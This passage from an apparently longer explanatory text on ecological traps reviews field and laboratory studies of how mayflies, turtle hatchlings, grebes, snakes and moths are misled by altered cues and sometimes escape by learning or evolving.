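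Better measures of preference are based on the choice itself. Migratory birds choose a territory each spring, so they probably prefer the places that fill first. Researchers can also check where the dominant animals live, where animals return year after year, and which habitats stay full when the population is small. Each of these measures can mislead (early arrivals may be older birds), so agreement among several is more convincing. An experiment that offers both options at once is the most direct test, although a laboratory leaves out competitors and other things that affect choices in the wild.

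The timing of settlement can show whether a poor habitat is a trap or just holds animals that a better habitat had no room for. *Detecting ecological traps in human‐altered landscapes* reports a two-year study of thick-billed longspurs, small grassland birds that nest in both prairie and crop fields in Montana. The crops are a trap if the birds prefer them but raise fewer young there. If the birds move into the crops only after the prairie has filled up, the crops just hold the surplus, even if the birds breed equally badly there.

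In 2006, Robertson and Hutto examined 45 papers that claimed to show an ecological trap or had been cited as showing one. Only five met all three criteria. Eight had a reasonable measure of preference, while 18 relied on density. Dwernychuk and Boag's duck study, which gave the ecological trap its name, did not qualify because it did not measure preference.

Three of the five studies had strong evidence. Two were experiments on insects that mistake asphalt or oil for water. In the third, Weldon and Haddad studied indigo buntings, songbirds that like forest edges. Experimenters cut clearings of different shapes, some with much more edge than others. The clearings with more edge attracted older males, which were more likely to come back the next year, but birds there raised fewer young, presumably because edges attract predators too. The other two studies had only one plot of each habitat,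 so Robertson and Hutto rated their evidence weak. In one, blackcaps settled first in a plantation of foreign trees, where more of their nests failed. In the other, chestnut-collared longspurs arrived at the same time in native grass and in stands of a foreign plant but bred less successfully among the foreign plants, which makes this an equal-preference trap.

A low pass rate does not mean that traps are rare. Many of the biologists behind the 45 papers had set out to study something else, and measuring preference and fitness together takes a lot of work. For example, *Nonideal nest box selection by tree swallows breeding in farmlands* (Courtois, Garant and colleagues, 2021) used ten years of records from 400 nest boxes in Quebec to measure both. The fitness measures were also often incomplete. Only one of the 45 papers estimated both adult survival and breeding success, and a nest site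 that does badly in one season may still be a good choice over a lifetime.

Later reviews have found more cases, but they covered different literatures, so their counts don't show whether the pass rate has risen. Stinson and Pejchar (2017) reviewed how introduced plants affect animals' reproduction and found evidence of traps in 16 articles, 39% of those that looked for them. However, only 15% of all the reproductive effects in their review were statistically significant, which suggests that many of the studies were too small to be conclusive. Hale and Swearer's *Ecological traps* (2016) notes that most research has compared a few neighbouring patches of habitat. *An overview of ecological traps in marine ecosystems* (Swearer, Morris and colleagues, 2023) reports that scientists have paid little attention to traps in the sea.

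Experiments on wild animals are scarce because researchers have to identify the misleading cue and then find a way to change it. *Experimental demonstration of an ecological trap for a wild bird* describes one such experiment on great tits, which prefer to nest in large cavities. An experimenter can choose the size of a nest box without changing the food supply around it. According to NestWatch's *Understanding an Ecological Trap*, the birds also lay more eggs in larger cavities, as though they expected plenty of insects. In towns, where ornamental plants support few caterpillars, they have more chicks than they can feed.

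### What happens to a trapped population

Robertson and Hutto define a trap by how individuals behave. Other biologists use the word only when a preferred habitat is bad enough to make the population decline. Such a decline is much harder to show than the behavior, and Robertson and Hutto caution against inferring one just because a trap exists.

In a review, Battin concluded from early models of trapped populations that a trap will usually drive a local population extinct. According to Schlaepfer and colleagues, the population dies out if it falls below some critical size before it has adapted. Fletcher, Orrock and Robertson (2012) modelled this process in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* and found that the outcome depends on how the trap came about.

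Fletcher and colleagues simulated birds in a landscape with room for 1,000 of them. In the best habitat, the population multiplies by about 1.07 a year, and in a second habitat by about 1.02. The birds tend to choose the best habitat, but they can't use a territory another bird has claimed, so some end up in the second. Young birds inherit their parent's preference with a random error. After 20 years, the researchers introduced a trap, a habitat where the population multiplies by only 0.83 a year, and ran the model for another 100 years.

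They introduced the trap in two ways. In a degradation trap, the best habitat declines to 0.83, but the birds still prefer it. In a novel-habitat trap, the best habitat stays the same, but land the birds could not use before becomes a poor habitat that looks just like the best one. Both cases had the same amount and quality of trap habitat.

To follow what happened, Fletcher and colleagues used the Price equation, a general formula for how selection changes the average of a trait:

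$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

$z$ is 1 for a bird that settles in the originally preferred habitat and 0 for one that settles elsewhere, $w$ is the bird's fitness, and bars mark averages. The covariance is negative when birds in the originally preferred habitat have lower average fitness than the others, and a stronger trap makes it more negative. The last term accounts for differences between parents' habitat choices and their offspring's.

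A simplified case shows how the race works. Suppose that three-quarters of the birds settle in a degraded habitat, the rest settle in the second habitat, and all their offspring choose the same habitat as their parents, which makes the last term zero. In the first year, the share of birds in the trap falls from 75% to 71%, but the population also shrinks by 12%. It keeps shrinking for about 16 years, to 38% of its original size, by which time most birds descend from those that settled in the second habitat. If 95% of the birds start in the trap, the population falls to 9% of its original size. A population of 1,000 would probably survive that, but one of 50 would be down to four or five birds, and a single bad year could wipe it out.

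Across 75,000 simulations, degradation traps led to extinction more often than novel-habitat traps, mainly because a novel-habitat trap leaves some of the best habitat in place, and birds that settle there offset part of the loss. Some populations shrank but persisted for the full century, even though the birds still preferred the trap. This may help explain why biologists find trapped populations that earlier models predicted would disappear.

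The first comparison was somewhat unfair because destroying the best habitat also lowers the average quality of the landscape. Fletcher and colleagues therefore ran the model again with a milder degradation that made the averages equal. Degradation traps were still worse, but by much less. The F value for trap type, which they used to compare how strongly each factor affected the outcome, fell from 2,883 to 195, so most of the extra danger in the first comparison seems to have come from the loss of good habitat. In both versions, the strength of the birds' initial preference and the size of the error in inheriting it mattered more than the type of trap.

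A trap can get worse as a population shrinks. In a crowded landscape, the trap habitat fills up, and the birds that arrive last have to breed in the better habitat, which they like less. When there are fewer birds, a larger share of them can breed in the trap habitat they prefer.

Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, modelled a network of populations linked by animals moving between them. Traps did the most harm when they made up a large share of the habitat, reduced fitness severely and were very attractive. More surprisingly, the results also suggest that species with high intrinsic fitness are the most susceptible.

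### A trap that formed in the laboratory

Field biologists usually discover a trap after it has formed, so they rarely know what the animals preferred beforehand. Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, measured preference and fitness before and after a trap appeared, although they had not set out to make one. They were testing whether they could breed a new preference into two-spotted spider mites, a common greenhouse pest with a generation time of about two weeks.

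The mites came from a stock that had been living on tomato. In each round, Mortier and Bonte put 100 females on a small piece of inedible film where a tomato leaf met a cucumber leaf, and after 24 hours they counted how many were on each plant. They bred only the females on tomato in one treatment and only those on cucumber in a second, and in a third, meant as a control, they alternated between the two rules from round to round. Each treatment had four separate populations and ran for ten generations. The offspring grew up on tomato, whichever plant their mothers had chosen.

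The treatments did not diverge, though they should have if the preference could evolve. The mites tended to choose cucumber throughout, and a statistical model with no change over time fitted the data slightly better than one with a trend. This happened even though selection was as harsh as such an experiment allows, since no female that made the "wrong" choice left offspring in the next round.

The mites' performance on the two plants did change. At the start, females produced similar numbers of young on both. By the end, they did better on tomato in all twelve populations, and also in the stock, which had stayed on tomato without selection on choice. The mites were therefore choosing the worse of two available plants, which is a severe trap.

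Mortier and Bonte think their mites varied too little in preference for selection to act on. Earlier selection may have eliminated the alternatives, or the mites may have lost them by chance, since the experiment began with just 100 individuals. Strong selection on a choice can evidently fail to change it, but ten generations is a short time, and the result does not show that spider mites can never evolve a different preference.

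This trap is unusual because the mites changed while the kinds of plants stayed the same. Mortier and Bonte suggest that the mites became worse at living on cucumber through genetic drift, the random changes in which genes a small population keeps. Drift could also have made them worse on tomato, but continued selection there would have held it in check. In Robertson and Hutto's scheme, this is a trap in which the outcome worsens and the cue stays the same, except that here the outcome worsened because the animal changed. Mortier and Bonte fit it into the usual account by treating the rest of the mite's genes as part of the environment in which its preference operates.

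This makes the experiment a weak model of what happens when people pave a road or spray a forest. It is better evidence for the more general claim that an animal's preference and its ability to do well on what it prefers can evolve separately. The mites kept or improved their ability to live on tomato relative to cucumber, but their choice of plant did not change to match.

Cucumber may also never have been the better choice. Mortier and Bonte suppose that the preference evolved when cucumber was more nutritious or safer from predators, but it gave no measurable advantage at the start of the experiment. Upbringing also affected the preference in a separate test. Mites raised on cucumber chose it more often than mites raised on tomato did, and the tomato-raised mites preferred it only slightly. Mortier and Bonte acknowledge that they would have needed mites raised on a third plant to be sure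 that any of the preference was inborn.

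## Insects drawn to polarized light and turtle hatchlings drawn to lamps

The spider mites ended up in a trap because they changed, whereas water insects and turtle hatchlings fall into one because people have changed the light around them. The insects lay eggs on roads that reflect light much as water does, and the hatchlings crawl inland towards lamps. Biologists have manipulated both kinds of light outdoors, so they know a good deal about what the animals respond to.

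### Why polarized light was a good sign of water

Light is a vibration of an electric field, at right angles to the direction in which the light travels. Sunlight vibrates in all such directions equally, so it is unpolarized. In horizontally polarized light, the horizontal vibrations are stronger than the rest. If $I_h$ is the intensity of the horizontal vibrations and $I_v$ that of the vibrations at right angles to them, the degree of polarization is

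$$d=\frac{I_h-I_v}{I_h+I_v}$$

This is 0 for unpolarized light and 100% for light that vibrates only horizontally.

Smooth water reflects horizontally polarized light better than light polarized in other directions. At the Brewster angle, about 53° from the vertical for water, it reflects only horizontally polarized light. Even at this angle, the light from a pond is not 100% polarized, because some light enters the water, scatters off the bottom or off floating particles, and comes out again.

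A rough calculation shows how much this matters. At the Brewster angle, water reflects about 3.9% of the unpolarized light that falls on it, all of it vibrating horizontally. If another $b$% comes back unpolarized from below the surface, then

$$d=\frac{3.9}{3.9+b}$$

The degree of polarization is about 80% when $b$ is 1 and about 30% when $b$ is 9. The light from below is in fact slightly vertically polarized, which lowers the figure further. *Susceptibility to ecological traps is similar among closely related taxa* (Robertson, Keddy-Hector and colleagues, 2018) reports that natural waters fall roughly between these two values. Deep, dark water is near the top of the range, and shallow or cloudy water is near the bottom. A smooth black object returns almost no light from below its surface, so it can polarize light more strongly than any pond. Solar panels, glass buildings and dark cars commonly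 reach 95 to 100%.

Before people made artificial polarizing surfaces, water was almost the only thing on land that reflected strong horizontally polarized light. Brightness was a poorer guide to water, because an insect sees a distant pond at a shallow angle, where the reflection of the sky is much stronger than the light from the water itself. The degree of polarization still depends on how deep and clear the water is, as Kriska, Bernáth and colleagues (2009) explain in *Degrees of polarization of reflected light eliciting polarotaxis*. For midges, it may also indicate how much food the larvae will find, according to *Reflected polarization leads chironomids oviposition habitat selection*.

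In *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*, Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) count more than 300 species of water insect that fly towards horizontally polarized light. Experimenters at first thought the yellow fever mosquito was an exception, but smells may override its response to polarization.

### What the mayflies over the road respond to

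Entomologists had noticed mayflies over roads before Kriska and colleagues began their experiments in 1996. Some thought the insects used roads as landmarks for swarming, as they use shorelines, while others thought wet roads attracted them by shining like water. Neither idea explains why mayflies laid eggs on a road near Budapest, because they don't lay on landmarks and they laid there even when the road was completely dry.

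Kriska and colleagues laid sheets of different materials on the road and counted how many mayflies landed on a 10 cm square of each in 30 seconds. In 14 such counts of one species on a May evening, a total of 530 mayflies landed on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminium foil.

The researchers also measured how bright each material was, relative to the foil, and how strongly it polarized light:

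| Surface | Relative brightness | Degree of polarization | Did mayflies come? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23% | 55% | In large numbers |
| Dry asphalt | 26% | 31% | Yes |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | 18% | 15% | A few |
| Matt black cloth | 24% | 9% | Hardly any |
| Shiny white plastic | 98% | 8% | Hardly any |
| Aluminium foil | 100% | 3% | Hardly any |

The mayflies ignored the foil and the white plastic, so they were not flying towards brightness. Darkness does not explain their choice either, because the matt black cloth was about as dark as the black plastic. The slightly shiny cloth, which polarized light weakly, drew 38 landings over ten counts, against 217 on the black plastic and 3 on a matt white cloth.

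Other checks supported this finding. The two plastics were the same polyethylene, so they presumably smelled alike, and the test surfaces were all equally warm. No swarm formed beside the black sheet when the researchers held it upright, but the swarm followed when they carried it slowly and kept it level. Mayflies netted and released over another material flew back to the black plastic, but those released over a second black sheet kept mating and laying eggs. After the evening's swarming ended, the insects roosted about equally on all the materials, so the preference seems to apply only to reproduction.

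The road itself may not have been a supernormal stimulus. Dry asphalt polarized 31% of the light and wet asphalt 51%, both within the natural range of water. (The researchers measured at a shallower angle than the Brewster angle, so approaching insects may have met stronger polarization.) The road may have been more attractive than the creek because its reflection was steady. Ripples, stones and tree shade broke the creek's reflection into patches, while the road lay under open sky. Warmer air above the road also kept the mayflies active for about 15 minutes longer than over the creek.

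### Beyond the natural range

Experimenters use trays of salad oil to test stronger polarization. The oil has a smooth surface like still water and traps whatever lands on it, and the shade of the tray sets the degree of polarization. In 2008, Kriska and colleagues put five trays, from white to black, on the road beside the creek. The black tray, which polarized about 92% of the blue light it reflected, caught 734 of the 939 mayflies. The dark grey tray, at 55%, caught 132, and the other three caught 73 in total.

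From these catches, Kriska and colleagues estimated the weakest polarization that attracts each species. The threshold was between 32% and 55% for one mayfly and between 55% and 92% for the other three species. Yet all four swarm at the dry road, where the measured polarization was only 31%. Part of the discrepancy comes from measuring at different angles. Also, the tray experiment measured preference rather than the weakest polarization an insect will accept. A mayfly that ignores a grey tray next to a black one might still land on the grey tray if the black one weren't there.

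Kriska and colleagues know of no data showing an upper limit, which would protect mayflies as the ceiling did in the worked example on decision rules. They think such a limit is highly improbable, given how many insects land on artificial surfaces.

Robertson and colleagues extended the test to flies whose larvae need water, working on lawns beside five tributaries of the Hudson River in New York State. At each site they set out rows of five oil trays at 5, 10 and 50 metres from the bank. The trays polarized 16, 28, 51, 87 and 99% of the light they reflected, so the middle three values ran from the lower end of the natural range to just above its top. They ran three two-hour sessions at each river around sunset, changing the order of the trays every 20 minutes.

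Robertson and colleagues caught 6,720 flies from 12 families, seven of which were common enough to analyse. All seven came in greater numbers as polarization rose, and their response was strongest at 87 to 99%, higher than natural water produces. In some families, such as the non-biting midges, the catch rose faster at higher polarization. The researchers think that selection favoured attraction to the polarization of real water and that the response to stronger polarization is a by-product. This is close to Staddon's explanation of why gulls prefer giant eggs.

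In some families, the response to polarization varied with distance from the river. Non-biting midges responded most steeply at 10 metres, while two families responded the same way at every distance. Catches of biting midges and long-legged flies rose with polarization at 5 and 50 metres but did not clearly rise at 10 metres, where the 99% tray caught fewer flies than the 87% tray. Flies could in principle evolve to avoid the strongest polarizers, but Robertson and colleagues point out that such avoidance should appear at every distance and mainly in cities, whereas their sites were sparsely populated and wooded. They found no single mechanism that explained all the patterns.

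The catches measure attraction, not lost offspring. The oil killed every fly it trapped, and the experiment did not compare how many offspring the flies would have left from a tray and from the river. The trapped flies also had not necessarily come to lay eggs. The evidence for harm is simpler: eggs laid on roads, glass or cars dry out. *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* reports that one female's packet holds 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, which indicates the size of the loss.

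### A bridge with lamps

At night, an ordinary lamp can lead insects to a polarizing surface they would otherwise have passed. Insects use the moon to guide their flight, and lamps resemble it, according to *The interface of ecological novelty and behavioral context* (Robertson, Campbell and colleagues, 2017).

Szaz, Horvath and colleagues (2015) observed this at a bridge over the Danube in northern Hungary and reported it in *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo*. Adults of this mayfly emerge in August, mate over the river and die by morning. Before laying their eggs, the females fly upstream, offsetting the downstream drift of eggs and larvae. They probably follow the river's band of horizontally polarized light.

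The bridge interrupts this band. Female mayflies gather in front of it, and most then fly up to the lamps, about 20 metres above the water. The asphalt road under the lamps reflects their light as horizontally polarized light, and the females lay their eggs there. In samples of dead mayflies from the road, 99% were female. A lamp over the river's edge drew thousands of mayflies, while the next one, over land, drew fewer than 50.

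To separate the two cues, Szaz and colleagues shone a torch over the river from the bank through a polarizing filter and a sheet of tracing paper. The beam was horizontally polarized when the filter was outermost, and equally bright but unpolarized when the paper was outermost. The polarized beam drew five to ten times as many mayflies.

It is puzzling that the lamps pull females away from the polarized river if polarization is so much more attractive. Szaz and colleagues suggest that the two cues work in sequence, so that the bright lamps draw the insects up and the road then prompts them to lay. The researchers compare their bridge with an unlit one, where females of another mayfly species also stopped at the break in the band but then laid their eggs in the river. This supports the idea that the lamps make the difference, although the species also differed. Polarization may not fully explain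 the landings on the road either, because females kept landing on a pale layer of dead mayflies and eggs, several centimetres thick, that polarized no light.

The bridge is not a freak case. Science News' *Confused mayflies wreak havoc on a Pennsylvania bridge* describes the same sequence in the United States. Another mayfly follows creeks upstream until a bridge deflects it, and then continues above the asphalt, as Egri, Pereszlényi and colleagues (2017) report in *How can Asphalt Roads Extend the Range of In Situ Polarized Light Pollution?*

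### Dragonflies and damselflies in Mexico

If artificial polarizers destroy enough eggs, selection should favour insects that avoid them. Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues looked for this in dragonflies and damselflies at four places in Jalisco, from a nature reserve to a small town. They counted cars in satellite images as a stand-in for artificial polarization, and found 0, 10, 137 and 257 at the four places.

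At five sites in each place, the researchers set out four metal trays beside natural water. Two were painted green and polarized about 80% of visible light, while two had a shiny steel base and polarized about 20%. One tray of each kind held water and the other was dry. They expected insects from the more polluted places to be less attracted to the polarizing traps and more attracted to water.

They found little sign of this. Across the whole community, a model that ignored pollution, surface and water predicted the insects' behaviour about as well as models that included them. Of the four most common species, two showed no preference among the trays. They saw one damselfly species more often on the green trays, but the difference was not quite significant, and the colour may have attracted it because it often perches on plants. Some species that lived at the sites never visited a tray.

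Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues offer three explanations. Selection may be weak, because an insect that visits a trap can leave and breed elsewhere. Selection may already have eliminated the species that didn't avoid the traps. Or the insects may put more weight on other features, such as depth, temperature or smell. The last explanation is consistent with the behavior of the only female they saw laying eggs, which used both trays that held water, regardless of how strongly each polarized light.

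The data are too limited to choose between these. Only 136 insects visited the trays, and 130 of them were male, although females lay the eggs. The study also had only one site at each pollution level, so any difference between sites could have had a cause other than pollution.

Dragonflies may be less easily misled than mayflies. In an earlier experiment in Hungary, which Kriska and colleagues reanalysed, the black and dark grey oil trays each caught about a third of the 203 dragonflies and damselflies, and the white tray caught 12%. Two of the species breed in pale, alkaline ponds, which polarize light weakly. An insect that depends on such ponds must respond to weak polarization, so a wider range of false ponds can attract it, but it has less reason to fly to the blackest one.

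### How hatchlings find the sea

Sea turtles usually bury their eggs high on the beach. The hatchlings dig themselves out, mostly at night, and must reach the water before they dry out or a predator finds them. On a natural beach, they move away from the high, dark outline of dunes and plants and towards the lower, relatively bright horizon over the sea (Marangoni, Davies and colleagues, 2022, *Impacts of artificial light at night in marine ecosystems*).

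Because these cues normally agree, watching hatchlings reach the sea does not reveal which of them matters. *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County* (McNally, Oakley and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the experiments that separated the cues. In 1991, Witherington and Bjorndal varied the wavelength and intensity of light. Hatchlings headed toward wavelengths below about 560 nanometres (including near-ultraviolet, violet and blue-green) and away from yellower light. In 1992, Salmon and colleagues examined brightness, silhouettes and the slope of the beach. The 2026 paper cites their study, among others, for the finding that hatchlings often crawl away from tall dark shapes rather than responding to light alone.

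Turtles differ in how they respond to colour. Fritsches reported in 2012 that Australian loggerheads do not avoid yellow light, and Marangoni and colleagues expect the harmful wavelengths and intensities to vary both between and within species.

A lamp behind the beach can draw a turtle hatchling steadily in the wrong direction, which biologists call misorientation, or leave it unable to hold any direction, so that it wanders or circles. The second is disorientation in the strict sense, though many studies use the word for both. A hatchling that circles has lost the ability to pick a direction and keep to it, but one that crawls straight to a car park still has that ability, just as the program in the coin game could still dodge obstacles on its way past the coin.

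### Nests in Pinellas County

Pinellas County, on Florida's Gulf coast, has bright seafront development and few natural dunes. McNally and colleagues analysed surveys of loggerhead nests there from 2018 to 2023. Each morning, surveyors followed the tracks hatchlings had left in the sand and recorded a disorientation event if at least five hatchlings from a nest had strayed.

Hatchlings emerged from 1,048 nests, and 377 of these (36%) had such an event. The share rose unevenly from 26% in 2018 to 50% in 2023. Florida's statewide average in 2018 was 3%. In the affected nests, an average of 54% of the hatchlings strayed. Of those that strayed, 39% still reached the water and 6% ended up on roads or in car parks.

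If the nests were similar in size, these figures imply that about 19% of all hatchlings strayed and about 12% never reached the sea. The second figure is probably too high, because people and tides erased some tracks that may have led to the water. Biologists generally presume the missing hatchlings died, but the surveyors could not follow each one.

The timing and location of the events fit the experiments on cues. Events were more common on dark nights. On average, 40% of the moon's face was lit on nights with an event, compared with 60% on nights without an event. Events were also less common high on the beach, where they affected 29% of nests in an average year, compared with 49% in the middle. Nests high on the beach are nearer the buildings, but a dune there can hide the lamps and gives hatchlings a dark shape to crawl away from.

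These are correlations, and McNally and colleagues did not measure the lamps near each nest. The tracks also don't show how much of the straying was misorientation, because they counted a hatchling that ended up in a yard as disoriented whether it crawled straight there or wandered.

### Hatchlings in the water

Lamps can also attract hatchlings after they reach the sea, even though hatchlings normally use the direction of the waves and a magnetic sense to swim away from the shore. Thums, Whiting and colleagues (2016), in *Artificial light on water attracts turtle hatchlings during their near shore transit*, tested the effect of light at a remote beach in Western Australia. They glued tiny sound transmitters to 40 green turtle hatchlings and tracked them through a grid of 36 underwater receivers. Half of the hatchlings set off in the dark and half while a 400-watt lamp shone from a boat at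 the edge of the grid. On the second night, the researchers reversed the order of the two conditions and moved the boat to the other side.

In the dark, the hatchlings fanned out from the beach in much the same way on both nights. With the lamp on, eight of ten swam to it on the first night, as did all six with usable tracks on the second (88% overall). They swam no more slowly than the others but spent 23% longer in the grid, averaging 19.5 minutes against 15.8.

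Most of this behaviour is misorientation, because the hatchlings took a clear course towards the wrong target. One, however, swam to the lamp, returned to the shore, and then left in another direction. The hatchlings eventually left the lamp and swam out to sea.

The delay matters because most hatchlings eaten by fish are caught near the shore, within the first hour. Thums and colleagues did not measure deaths, though one transmitter stayed in the grid for 28 hours, probably inside a predator. The sample was small and the lamp strong, but the experiment is better evidence of light's effect than the Pinellas tracks because the researchers switched the lamp on and off themselves.

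### A stretched cue and a rival source

The insects and the hatchlings go wrong for different reasons. A black oil tray polarizes reflected light more strongly than any pond does, so a mayfly's attraction to polarized light draws it to a stimulus stronger than any its ancestors met. On a lit beach, the horizon over the sea is still about as bright as it was, but a lamp now competes with it. More natural light should therefore help the hatchlings, and hatchlings from the Pinellas nests did have less trouble on moonlit nights. A pond can't compete with a black tray in the same way, because light scattered back from below the pond's surface reduces the polarization.

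The division is not strict. The dry road near Budapest polarized light no more strongly than some natural water, so it may have drawn mayflies mainly as a second, steadier source of polarized light next to the creek. A floodlight is far brighter than the night horizon over the sea. Both effects occur at the Danube bridge, where lamps first draw insects away from the river and the road then polarizes light as water does.

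### Do the populations decline?

The harm to individual insects is clear, but nobody has shown that it reduces their populations. Robertson and colleagues call the effect on populations unclear. Szaz and colleagues think the bridge they studied is unlikely to threaten the Danube's mayflies on its own, because each female lays so many eggs, but that a city with many such bridges might. They know of no field study that has measured the effect on a population, and existing models of trapped populations deal with longer-lived vertebrates.

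A female that lays all her eggs on a road leaves no offspring. The effect on a river's population therefore depends on the share of its females that end up on roads, which these studies do not report. *Unexpected Attraction of Polarotactic Water-Leaving Insects to Matt Black Car Surfaces* describes the mayfly at the bridge as endangered and protected in Europe, but roads may not be the cause, because mayflies in general have also lost habitat to farming, building and drainage.

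For turtles, the loss of young is better documented, but its effect on the population is just as uncertain. Marangoni and colleagues explain that the long-term effect of lamps is hard to isolate because turtles take decades to mature and face many other dangers on the way. Central west Florida, which includes Pinellas County, is one of the state's fastest-growing nesting areas for loggerheads, but this growth offers limited reassurance. The females nesting there now hatched decades ago, and the hatchlings lost since 2018 would not yet be old enough to nest.

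## How animals escape traps, and why many do not

A mayfly that lays all her eggs on a road dies before she can choose again, so learning cannot help her. Some trapped animals get another chance and can learn from their first mistake. A population can also evolve a different response, or people can change the surroundings that mislead it.

### What learning requires

*Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* breaks learning into four steps. The animal perceives a cue, responds to it, experiences an outcome and adjusts its response. To escape a trap by learning, it therefore has to survive the mistake, meet the same choice again and connect the bad outcome with the cue.

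People brought the cane toad to Australia in 1935, and it is poisonous at every stage of its life, including as a tadpole. Caller and Brown (2013), in *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion*, found that Australian rainbowfish learned to avoid toad tadpoles after repeated exposure, even if their population had never lived alongside toads. Fish from those toad-free populations overgeneralized, though, and began avoiding tadpoles in general.

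Delayed harm can keep an animal from learning, even if it breeds many times. Female frogs often leave a pond after laying their eggs. If a warmer climate dries the pond before the tadpoles mature, the mother isn't there to see it, so she has no reason to choose a deeper pond next time. Male house finches prefer to feed near sick birds, and a finch that falls ill later has little to link the illness to where it fed.

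Past variability makes a change harder to notice. If a food used to be bad one time in ten, three bad meals in a row would happen by chance only one time in a thousand, so they would be a clear sign that something had changed. If it used to be bad half the time, three bad meals in a row would happen by chance one time in eight. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* therefore predicts that animals will persist longest with options that were erratic but good on average.

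Learning can also lead animals into a trap. Gannets learn to follow fishing boats for discarded fish, which are easy to get but poor food for their chicks. To escape, a gannet would have to learn to avoid the boats even though it gets food every time it follows one.

### Grebes that learned the wrong lesson

Kloskowski (2021), in *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive*, studied birds that survive a poor choice of nesting site, choose again and still do badly. Red-necked grebes in eastern Poland nest on carp ponds. Some ponds hold newly hatched carp, which are too small for adult grebes to eat in spring but grow into good food for the chicks by early summer. Others hold year-old carp. The smaller of these feed the adults in spring but soon grow too big for chicks to swallow. The year-old carp also deplete the insects and amphibians the chicks could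 eat instead. Many broods on these ponds die.

Many birds return to last year's territory if they did well there and move if they did badly, a rule called win-stay, lose-switch. Kloskowski recorded 93 such decisions by 53 marked birds. The birds left good ponds in only 12 of 53 cases but poor ponds in 33 of 40. Of those 33 moves, 25 were to ponds that had been good the year before, and some of the birds had visited their future pond during the previous season.

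But the fish farmers often changed which ponds held which fish, and 26 of the 33 moves ended on a poor pond. Good and poor ponds were about equally common, so the birds would have done better by choosing at random. They would also have done better if they had all stayed, because 21 of the 40 poor ponds were good the next year, while only 10 of the 40 decisions put a bird on a good pond.

A simple model shows when the rule works. Suppose that a share $q$ of all ponds, good and poor alike, change quality each year. A bird that stays on a poor pond then has a probability $q$ of finding it good next year. If the bird moves to a pond that was good, the probability is $1-q$. Moving is better only if

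$$1-q>q,\quad\text{or}\quad q<\tfrac{1}{2}$$

On natural waters, where food supplies are more consistent, the rule probably works well for grebes. In Kloskowski's study area, $q$ ranged from 0.2 to 1, depending on the site and year. At 0.2, moving raises the chance of a good pond from 20% to 80%, but at 1, moving guarantees a poor one.

The grebes could avoid the trap by refusing ponds that have catchable fish in spring. Kloskowski points out that this would mean ignoring food they can eat immediately, which on natural waters can be a reliable sign of good habitat. He did not know most of the birds' full breeding histories, so he could not tell whether they improve over many seasons.

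### Evolving a way out

Evolution can change a response that individuals can't unlearn, but only if animals differ in that response and their offspring inherit the difference. Enough animals must also survive to breed while the new response spreads, and they must be able to perceive some difference between the trap and the good option. The spider mites that kept choosing cucumber through ten generations of harsh selection probably lacked inherited variation in that preference.

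Red-bellied black snakes in Australia seem to have escaped a trap created by cane toads. The snakes eat mainly frogs, and eating a large cane toad usually kills them. Phillips and Shine (2006), in *An invasive species induces rapid adaptive change in a native predator*, compared 12 snakes from places where toads had lived for 40 to 60 years with 12 from places that toads had not reached. They offered each snake a dead frog and, on another day, a dead toad with its large poison glands removed. All 24 snakes ate the frog. Six of the 12 from toad-free places also ate the toad, but none of the 12 from places with toads did.

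To test whether the snakes could have learned this, Phillips and Shine fed mice and lizards to 16 snakes from toad-free places, then laced one meal with toad poison. The dose was about two-thirds of the amount that kills half of snakes. Afterwards, the snakes ate the same kind of prey as readily as before. The change therefore more likely evolved than was learned, and it took fewer than 23 generations of about three years each.

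Moderate selection would have been enough. Suppose half the snakes ate toads at first, toad-eaters left 20% fewer young than the rest, and all young behaved like their parents. After 13 generations, or about 40 years, only about 5% of the snakes would still eat toads.

The evidence for an inherited aversion is still indirect. Nobody had measured whether black snakes inherit their prey preferences, although garter snakes do. The snakes in toad country might instead have evolved an ability to learn from one bad meal. The laced mice and lizards also didn't smell or taste like toads, so the experiment could have missed an aversion that snakes learn only from toads.

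The snakes in areas with toads had also become more resistant to the poison, so the mistake harms them less. A North American butterfly may be escaping a trap through greater tolerance alone. It lays eggs on garlic mustard, an introduced plant on which its caterpillars do poorly. Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing (2017), in *Trojan Females and Judas Goats*, report that the caterpillars now do better on garlic mustard in areas where it is more abundant than the native host plants.

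Other predators have fared differently with the same toads. Pettit, Crowther and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads*, surveyed two species of large monitor lizard at 45 sites. One species collapsed when the toads arrived and had not recovered at most sites, including some that toads had occupied for 80 years. The other was largely unaffected, perhaps because it had more kinds of food available. Crocodiles changed much faster than the snakes. *Shifts in the foraging tactics of crocodiles following invasion by toxic prey* reports that populations that had lived with toads for less than eight years generally refused toad baits, while crocodiles new to toads took them as often as chicken baits. Eight years is very little time for evolution in an animal that matures so slowly. The survivors may have learned to avoid toads, or the crocodiles most willing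 to eat them may have died.

Artificial light should also select strongly against the animals it misleads, but *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks under artificial light at night* describes the evidence for evolved responses as limited so far. The spindle ermine moth is one of the better cases. In *Reduced flight-to-light behaviour of moth populations*, Altermatt and Ebert (2016) raised caterpillars from bright cities and dark countryside in the same conditions, then released the adults in a cage with a lamp at the far end. The city moths had a 30% weaker tendency to fly to the lamp.

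This doesn't necessarily mean that lamps attract them less. Van de Schoot, Merckx and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary change in flight-to-light response in urban moths*, measured 680 of the same moths and found that the city moths had slightly smaller wings, with about 4% less wing area in males. Moths with smaller wings were less likely to reach the lamp, although this link was clear only in females. City moths may simply fly less, which would protect them from lamps but might also make it harder to find food and mates. The caterpillars came from the wild, so effects of their mothers or their earliest days could also explain part of the difference.

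### Making a trap less harmful or less attractive

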